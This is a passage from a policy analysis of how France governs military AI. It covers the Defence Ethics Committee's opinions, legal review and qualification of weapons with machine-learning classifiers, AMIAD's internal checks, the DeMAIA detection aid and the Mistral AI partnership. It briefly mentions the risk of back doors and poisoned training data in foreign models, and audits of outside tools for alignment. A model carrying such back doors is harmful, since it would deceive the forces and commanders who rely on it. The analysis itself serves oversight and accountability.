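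The human factors questions cover the operator's understanding, mental load and training. A sailor with a few seconds to react can take in a label and perhaps a confidence score, but little more. Training would have to include cases in which the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence.

Lost communications are less of a problem for a gun on a crewed ship than for a drone, but battle damage could still cut the gun off from the ship's command centre. The ministry's joint doctrine centre already required semi-autonomous mobile systems that unintentionally lose their link to keep strictly to the last framework they received, which may mean going into standby. The ship could be lost if a gun meant to stop missiles went into standby, so the navy might instead allow it to engage only fast incoming missiles until the link returns. Appendix 5 also covers "degraded" modes, so the testers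 would have to find out how well the classifier works after its camera fails.

The questions on upgrades also concern the legal review. Adding the classifier should reopen the review even under the old rule, because it changes how the gun selects what to shoot. The committee's trigger for a new review would remove any doubt. A later update that added small boats to the list of targets should also reopen it.

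Routine retraining is a harder case. Suppose engineers train the classifier on another year of recordings without changing the list of targets. The gun's functions are formally unchanged, but it may make new mistakes. Under the existing rule, someone has to judge whether the earlier legal opinion still holds. The committee's trigger does not clearly help, because the gun already has that autonomy. Continuing validation under guideline 13 would at least provide test results to inform the judgment.

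If the frigate sails from Toulon to the Gulf with no update, the rule that the committee quoted may not apply, because it covers only changes in the weapon, the means or the doctrine. Guideline 18 would still require a regulated process, because the move changes the field of employment. That requirement may be the committee's most useful addition for weapons that rely on machine learning.

### Signs of uptake

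Guidelines 13 and 18 are the easiest to compare with a later ministry text, the Direction générale de l'armement's *Circulaire N° 2024/118/ARM/DGA/D relative à l'exercice de l'autorité technique* (2025), dated 20 December 2024. Under the circular, the DGA directorate in charge of a weapons programme formally qualifies the system. It may first ask the DGA's technical authority, whose engineers work independently of the project team, for an opinion on safety. The engineers can recommend limits on use or impose prohibitions, and the DGA can repeat the process when the system changes. A programme that proceeds without their opinion must record and explain that choice.

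An independent check that continues during service is in the spirit of guideline 13. But the circular deals with safety in the ordinary engineering sense. It lists the crew, the operators and friendly troops nearby as the people exposed to danger. People aboard an airliner that the frigate's classifier mistook for a missile do not obviously fit that list. The circular's definitions, scope and procedure also contain no special rules for AI or autonomy.

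Another difference is that the technical authority normally gives no opinion on an unmodified commercial product that the forces use as its maker intended, whereas the committee wanted its risk analysis to include off-the-shelf software. Commanders may also depart from a safety opinion on their own responsibility when military circumstances justify it, and the technical authority, once informed, assesses the effect on the system. This is looser than the regulated process in guideline 18. A safety opinion and an ethical risk analysis are different things, so these differences do not amount to a refusal of the committee's advice. The head of each DGA technical division must write a document applying the circular to that division's field, and those documents could contain rules on AI.

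A call for trustworthy AI in such a document would not by itself be evidence of the committee's influence, because the ministry was already using such language. In September 2019, four months before the committee's launch, the ministry's AI Task Force published its report on AI in support of defence. Its guiding principles included relying on trustworthy, controlled and responsible AI. The research strategy in Vie publique's edition of the report included directing research towards critical systems and evaluating AI to guide investment. The DGA's own guide to AI development was also under way by then. The committee evidently knew of such documents, because in 2021 it referred to specification and qualification guidelines for AI and asked the ministry to keep documents of this kind up to date.

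The ministry also influenced the committee. When the committee listed the military benefits of AI in 2025, it drew on the Task Force report, including for the claim that AI can help soldiers distinguish combatants from non-combatants.

Individual weapons are no easier to interpret. According to Pelliard, the French F21 torpedo uses AI to help it find and engage its assigned target before enemy defences stop it. He says the torpedo could pick the wrong target, but notes that a human still decides whether to fire after considering the surroundings. Guideline 18 concerns this kind of function, but Pelliard does not discuss how the DGA qualified it.

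Pelliard also describes "controlled decision-making autonomy", which the shipbuilder Naval Group is developing for naval drones. It sets limits on a mission, which can include time and space, much like the committee's employment framework. He credits the company and does not mention the committee, and engineers could easily arrive at such limits without the committee's advice. A contract or programme specification that required one of the committee's analyses would be far better evidence of the committee's influence than this similarity.

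### From guideline 15 to guideline 1

The committee returned to legal review in January 2025, in an opinion published in English as *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. It reasoned that an AI technology is not a weapon in itself, so no treaty could prohibit it as an unlawful weapon. But some military uses of AI may count as methods of combat whose effects nobody can limit, which the law of armed conflict already forbids.

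The committee then called for a full legal review whenever the ministry develops an AI technology or integrates one into a system the armed forces use. Its 2021 request had covered only lethal weapons. The new request would also cover DeMAIA, which detects people and equipment up to three kilometres from a Griffon armoured vehicle and marks them on the crew's screens. The committee cited DeMAIA as an example of combat decision support but did not say whether anyone had reviewed its legality.

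A good argument for the wider scope is that unarmed systems can later be armed. Malbec points to the American Predator drone, which began as a surveillance aircraft and later carried Hellfire missiles, and quotes a 2012 warning from Jeangène Vilmer, who later joined the committee, that armies can easily arm surveillance systems that have never passed a legal test. Software makes this easier still. If the frigate's classifier had begun as an aid on an operator's screen, the navy could later have connected it to the gun. A review at the first stage would not replace one at the second, but it would give the later reviewers a starting point.

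The committee's 2025 guideline on legality is very close to its 2021 one. In 2021 the committee asked the ministry to "define" appropriate methods for monitoring legality, given the new challenges of autonomy. In 2025 it wrote that appropriate methods for verifying legality "must be applied", considering the new risks of AI. In the paragraph before the 2025 guideline, it added that this should happen "in accordance with ministerial procedures", which it did not name.

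The committee may have asked again because the ministry had not finished the work. Alternatively, the ministry may have developed new methods and kept them private, which would explain the change from defining methods to applying them. Committee members had access to classified information, so they could have known about methods they could not describe.

The second explanation depends heavily on one verb. The official English text of 2021 words guideline 15 in two slightly different ways, so the translators did not treat every phrase as exact. Stronger evidence comes from 2025, when the committee described the French procedure in almost the same words as in 2021 and cited its own earlier opinion for the rule on upgrades. If the ministry had changed the procedure in between, the 2025 description would probably show some sign of it.

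Guideline 1 seems most likely to be a standing reminder that the committee carried over from autonomous weapons to AI in general, though the work could still be unfinished. The repetition has already caused some confusion about who deserves credit for the practice, since Malbec presents review across a weapon's life cycle as the committee's first recommendation of 2025, when the committee was describing what France already did.

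In its March 2026 answer to Tabarot, the ministry referred to "concrete measures" to make military AI safe, robust and responsible, but did not mention legal review, procurement or qualification. The omission is weak evidence that nothing had changed, because she had asked about international rules.

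## How has defence AI been governed since AMIAD was created, and where does the committee fit?

Since 2024, ministers have governed defence AI largely through AMIAD, an agency that builds, buys and gives technical opinions on AI systems. Its organising text provides for conformity checks and a legal and ethics team but gives the Defence Ethics Committee no role. AMIAD's director says the agency nevertheless works with the committee. In January 2025 the committee extended its advice from weapons to software that helps people decide. It is unclear how far AMIAD has followed that advice, and the ministry's largest announcements since then have been about acquiring AI faster.

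### The 2024 strategy and the new agency

Sébastien Lecornu issued a ministerial AI strategy as an instruction on 18 January 2024 and presented it at the École polytechnique on 8 March. In his address (Lecornu 2024, *Ordre du jour*), he compared AMIAD to the atomic energy commission that General de Gaulle created in 1945, and said the new agency would let France master AI without depending on other powers. A decree of 23 April created AMIAD with effect from 1 May.

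The reference number of the January instruction ends in "DR", which probably stands for *diffusion restreinte*, or restricted circulation, so any ethical rules in the strategy may not be public. The strategy's main aim is public, and the committee described it as accelerating the use of AI in defence. In its July 2024 slides, *Défense et IA* (2024), AMIAD described its mission as putting AI into production.

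The deputy Anne Le Hénanff listed AMIAD's six missions in an October 2024 budget report for the Assemblée nationale. The agency carries out the ministry's AI policy, runs ministerial AI projects, acts as technical authority, promotes defence AI, leads academic research and forms partnerships, but the list does not include ethics.

Le Hénanff put AMIAD's running budget at about 2 million euros for 2025 and its planned staff at 200 that year and 300 in 2026. The running budget evidently excludes most project funding. According to Research Professional News' *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff*, Lecornu promised the agency around 300 million euros a year, or all of the 2 billion planned for defence AI between 2024 and 2030. But AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, later told deputies that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all the money to him, and that many programmes,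 such as the combat drone, stayed with the DGA. AMIAD's own checks therefore cover only part of French defence AI.

The ministry ordered a classified supercomputer, Asgard, for a fort at Suresnes, near Paris. The Ministère des Armées (2024) called it the largest classified computing capacity for AI in Europe. Le Hénanff said it would let the ministry train models on secret data, avoid relying on foreign models that might stop being freely available, and reduce the risk of back doors or poisoned training data.

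### Who tests AMIAD's systems, and who answers for them

Rondepierre signed the agency's organising text, the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), on 4 September 2024. Under it, he reports to the minister through an executive committee, which the minister chairs and which sets AI strategy. The executive committee's permanent members are the chief of defence staff, the head of the DGA, the secretary general for administration and the director general for digital affairs. The ministry's inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, may send a representative.

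The ethics committee has no seat on the executive committee, but all four people who can refer questions to it, including the minister, do. They could easily ask for its opinion when they discuss a difficult system, though the instruction does not require them to.

AMIAD's director is also the ministry's technical authority for defence AI. His technical deputy prepares the opinions he issues in that role and manages the agency's AI engineers and software developers. A separate "quality, certification, data" unit assesses whether AMIAD's products conform to requirements and sets the method for evaluating external products. The agency's technical branch may label and, where appropriate, certify defence AI products.

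These checks are real but not very independent. The quality unit reports to the deputy director for projects, who must also get products into use and keep them on schedule. AMIAD's director, unlike the DGA's technical authority, is responsible both for delivering a product and for the technical opinion on it. A cautious director could still refuse to release a bad system, but the instruction does not assign anyone outside the agency to check the director's decision.

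It also does not specify who authorises operational use. DGA qualification fills much of that gap for weapons programmes, but the position is less clear for software that AMIAD develops itself and hands to a regiment. The committee did not settle this either, since its 2025 opinion leaves deployment to "the responsible authorities".

The legal and ethics unit is one of AMIAD's support functions, alongside finance, purchasing and communications. It supports purchasing, recruitment and partnerships and advises the agency's management, but it has no power to stop a project. With the legal affairs directorate, it also leads legal and ethical thinking about AI within the ministry. This work overlaps considerably with the committee's, but the instruction does not mention the committee or provide for any exchange with it.

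Rondepierre described a closer relationship when he appeared before the defence commission on 29 January 2025. According to the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025), he said that AMIAD worked with the ethics committee, which had visited the agency in 2024, and that AMIAD's expertise informed their dialogue. He added that AMIAD did not draw up AI ethics for the ministry. The Socialist deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether the committee was sufficient, given how fast the technology was changing. Rondepierre doubted it was his place to judge.

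He did say that the ministry had a clear doctrine and principles, that it had worked out in detail the guarantees it must offer, and that he could give deputies evidence of the ethical approach for any system they asked about. Asking for that evidence would be a good test of the whole arrangement, but no deputy at the hearing named a system.

Rondepierre said that command remains responsible and that AMIAD must supply the means to exercise that responsibility. He gave the example of a drone that loses its radio link to jamming. He said command could set the employment framework and the conditions for firing before launch, so that the machine acts on a clear order. This drone closely resembles the committee's partially autonomous weapon, but he didn't use that term or refer to the committee's 2021 opinion. An armed force could well use the phrase "employment framework" without taking it from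 the committee.

He was less convincing when he said that the engineers who build these systems know their effects very exactly and can explain them. As with the frigate's classifier, error rates from testing may not hold on unfamiliar scenes. The committee was more cautious, wanting to know how a system behaves on data unlike its training data and warning that AI could become a black box for commanders.

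### The 2025 opinion: from weapons to advice

The committee had left decision support out of its 2021 opinion. Its April 2022 opinion on combatants' digital environment began to return to the subject, calling for special attention to human factors. In 2025 the committee repeated that guideline and applied it to AI, asking for ergonomic studies under real operational conditions, including when equipment is damaged or working poorly.

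Lecornu's request for an opinion on "artificial intelligence in defence" allowed the committee to go much further. The January 2025 opinion, which the Ministry of the Armed Forces also published in English, contains nine principles and twelve guidelines. The committee noted that military AI is much broader than autonomous weapons, and considered uses from pilot training and translation to targeting. Six of its examples were systems that AMIAD had shown at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024, so the agency evidently shaped the committee's picture of military AI. The committee's influence on AMIAD is harder to find, because the agency's organising instruction predates the opinion by four months.

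The committee's main safeguards apply before a system reaches the forces. Under principle 7, a system must have clearly defined use cases and be tested, verified and approved for them, and the ministry must review those checks as the system and its uses change. Guideline 2 calls for assessment and qualification in proportion to the expected benefits and the risks, so a tool that identifies spare parts would need less of both than one that helps choose targets.

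The committee also specified that a dependable system must produce results that match its purpose and keep working through attacks, misuse and unexpected inputs. Documents should explain the system's purpose, methods, training data and the responsibilities of its makers, so that commanders can ask informed questions and the forces can justify its use to political leaders.

The committee wanted people to keep the power to evaluate and refuse risks once a system is in use. It said commanders and operators must keep the right to decide differently from the machine, based on their own assessment, experience, intuition or discussion with their teams. It also said that the ministry should treat their doubts as legitimate and that a commander who doubts a result should verify it whenever possible.

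This is the committee's best answer to the risk of blind trust in decision support, which it had set aside in 2021. But in another passage, the committee wanted decision-support tools to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a commander under time pressure suffers cognitive overload. The commander is then least able to check the proposal, and a right to disagree is of little use without the time and information to exercise it.

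At the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Catherine Hervieu raised this problem, citing Israeli operators who reportedly examined suggested targets only briefly before ordering strikes. Rondepierre declined to comment on Israel. He accepted that humans could not keep up if the cycle of observing, deciding and acting shrank towards zero, but said this was a choice people make when they design and use the tools. The committee had listed shortening that cycle among the advantages of AI. Neither Rondepierre nor the committee proposed a minimum time for human review.

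The committee's opinion largely matched the ministry's view on the value of developing military AI quickly. The committee opposed any prohibition on research and warned that heavy European regulation could leave the French forces with only "AI developed by others". It also worried that civilian rules for administrative software might obstruct operations.

### What the opinion would require of DeMAIA

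DeMAIA, AMIAD's detection aid for the Griffon armoured vehicle, makes these guidelines more concrete. The crew cannot easily watch six camera feeds at once, so DeMAIA draws a red rectangle around any person or equipment it detects, even at the edge of a forest.

The use case would have to be defined first, because showing the crew where to look is quite different from showing them what to shoot. The committee did not claim that DeMAIA can tell a soldier from a farmer, so a rectangle should only prompt a closer look. If the army later sent the rectangles to a gunner's sight as possible targets, that would be a new use case, and it would need new tests under principle 7.

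Those tests would need realistic proportions of empty scenery. Suppose, with invented figures, that one camera view in a thousand contains an enemy, and that DeMAIA marks 95% of those views but also 1% of the empty ones. In 100,000 views it would mark 95 correctly and 999 wrongly, so fewer than one marked view in eleven would contain an enemy. If half the test images contained enemies, about 99% of the same program's marks would be correct. A crew trained to expect 99% would trust the program far too much, and might ignore it after a week of false alarms.

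Under Guideline 3, training and test data should be controlled and match military use as closely as possible. For the Griffon, that would mean images from its own cameras, taken in the terrain where the army expects to fight, with labels the ministry can check. The ministry would have to pay for this, as the committee acknowledged.

The adjustable automation in guideline 6 might let the commander raise DeMAIA's sensitivity where an ambush is likely and lower it on a busy road. Each setting produces a different balance of false alarms and missed people, so testers would have to examine the whole permitted range under principle 7, and a wider range would mean more testing.

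Guidelines 9 and 10 would then require the ministry to decide who is responsible for what. A missed vehicle might be the fault of an annotator who labelled images badly, an engineer who set the wrong threshold, an officer who approved the system for unsuitable terrain, or a crew member who stopped watching. In the French text of guideline 9, the Comité d'éthique de la défense used the verb *formaliser*, which suggests written chains of responsibility more strongly than the English "define". For DeMAIA, a written chain of responsibility would also have to account for AMIAD being both developer and assessor.

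The right to overrule the system protects the crew well against false alarms, since a commander can look at a rectangle and dismiss it. It helps much less when DeMAIA misses someone, because nothing appears on the screen to question. Crews would have to keep practising ordinary lookout, as guideline 8 recommends, and report misses so that engineers could correct the model. It is unclear which of these steps AMIAD and the army took for DeMAIA.

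### Mistral AI and the control of data

AMIAD's main industrial partner is Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models. The two planned to sign a memorandum at the opening of AMIAD's research centre in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025). A three-year framework agreement followed. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that the ministry notified the company of the agreement on 16 December 2025 and put AMIAD in charge of it. The agreement also covers public bodies such as ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service.

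A French supplier fits the committee's concern with sovereignty, but guideline 3 is about data. The ministry could run a French model on its own computers and still know little about its training data. To satisfy the guideline, the contract would have to give the ministry information about that data, or at least the means to test and retrain the model on the ministry's own data. It is not clear whether the contract does so. Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD audits outside tools for security and "alignment", to find out exactly what they contain. Such an audit would help, though it is weaker than control over training.

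How much control the ministry needs depends on the use. In the paragraph before guideline 3, the committee limited the requirement to tools that must give very reliable results, although the guideline omits this condition. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists the uses of the Mistral partnership as drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and directing the Pendragon robotic unit. A lawyer can correct a badly drafted clause before signing, but an error in directing robots could be much harder to reverse. One general approval of Mistral's models would therefore not meet guideline 2.

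Even a contract with excellent data clauses would be weak evidence of the committee's influence, because Lecornu had already made sovereignty the purpose of AMIAD in March 2024 and the ministry had ordered Asgard before the opinion appeared.

### Speed and safeguards since 2025

Critics could reasonably describe AMIAD as an agency for speeding up adoption, with ethics left to an advisory body. Rondepierre told deputies that the agency had accepted risk from the start, including the risk of making mistakes. He was talking about new ways of working, so it would be unfair to read this as indifference to dangerous weapons. He also said that nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that command could not control. However, the agency has targets for staff and products but no comparable published target for ethical review.

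Le Hénanff had raised a related problem in October 2024, warning that people might take the lack of a specific legal framework for defence AI as either permission or a prohibition. She thought ethical charters reduced this risk and feared that too many rules would inhibit developers, so she recommended considering whether to create a framework. She also wanted clearer governance, because AMIAD's responsibilities overlapped with those of several other bodies. None of her five recommendations on defence AI proposed a role for the ethics committee.

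The ministry's reorganisation dealt mainly with the overlap. A new digital commissariat took over three digital bodies from September 2025, and AMIAD was due to join it in 2026, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Réorganisation du numérique au ministère, création du Commissariat au numérique de Défense*. Rondepierre had expected AMIAD to keep its direct link to the minister after the move.

Catherine Vautrin then strengthened the legal basis for buying defence AI quickly. On 19 June 2026, while opening AMIAD's new building at Bruz, near Rennes, she designated it an essential security interest. The ministry defined defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. According to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), the designation opens exceptional purchasing procedures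 under European law and could cut some delays from months to weeks. AMIAD is responsible for implementing it. The announcement does not mention ethics or the committee.

Faster purchasing does not necessarily shorten testing, since the ministry could sign a contract in three weeks and then spend a year on qualification. But the designation covers the systems for which the committee's safeguards matter most, and the ministry could have attached those safeguards to the new procedures if it had wanted to give them more weight.

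The DGA is also rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that military systems can use AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Open architectures would make faulty models easier to replace, but would also make changes more frequent. Principle 7 would require someone to repeat the relevant checks after each important change, and the new clauses would be a good place to specify who does this and who pays for it.

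Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) reports that several allied countries will develop and evaluate military AI at a centre due to open in summer 2027. The centre could expand evaluation by testers from outside AMIAD, but France would still have to answer the committee's questions about command and responsibility itself.

Decision support is becoming a larger part of French plans. Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral AI, Thales and Safran, failed to win European funding in 2026 (La Lettre, *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels*, 2026). The committee's questions about overload and disagreement would apply to such a system at headquarters level, where one bad recommendation can affect many units.

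High-intensity warfare makes those questions harder. Pêcheur announced in December 2025 that it would be the subject of the committee's next opinion. The 2025 opinion already cited such combat as a reason to automate certain tasks, but did not say which tasks commanders should never hand over, however fast the fighting becomes.
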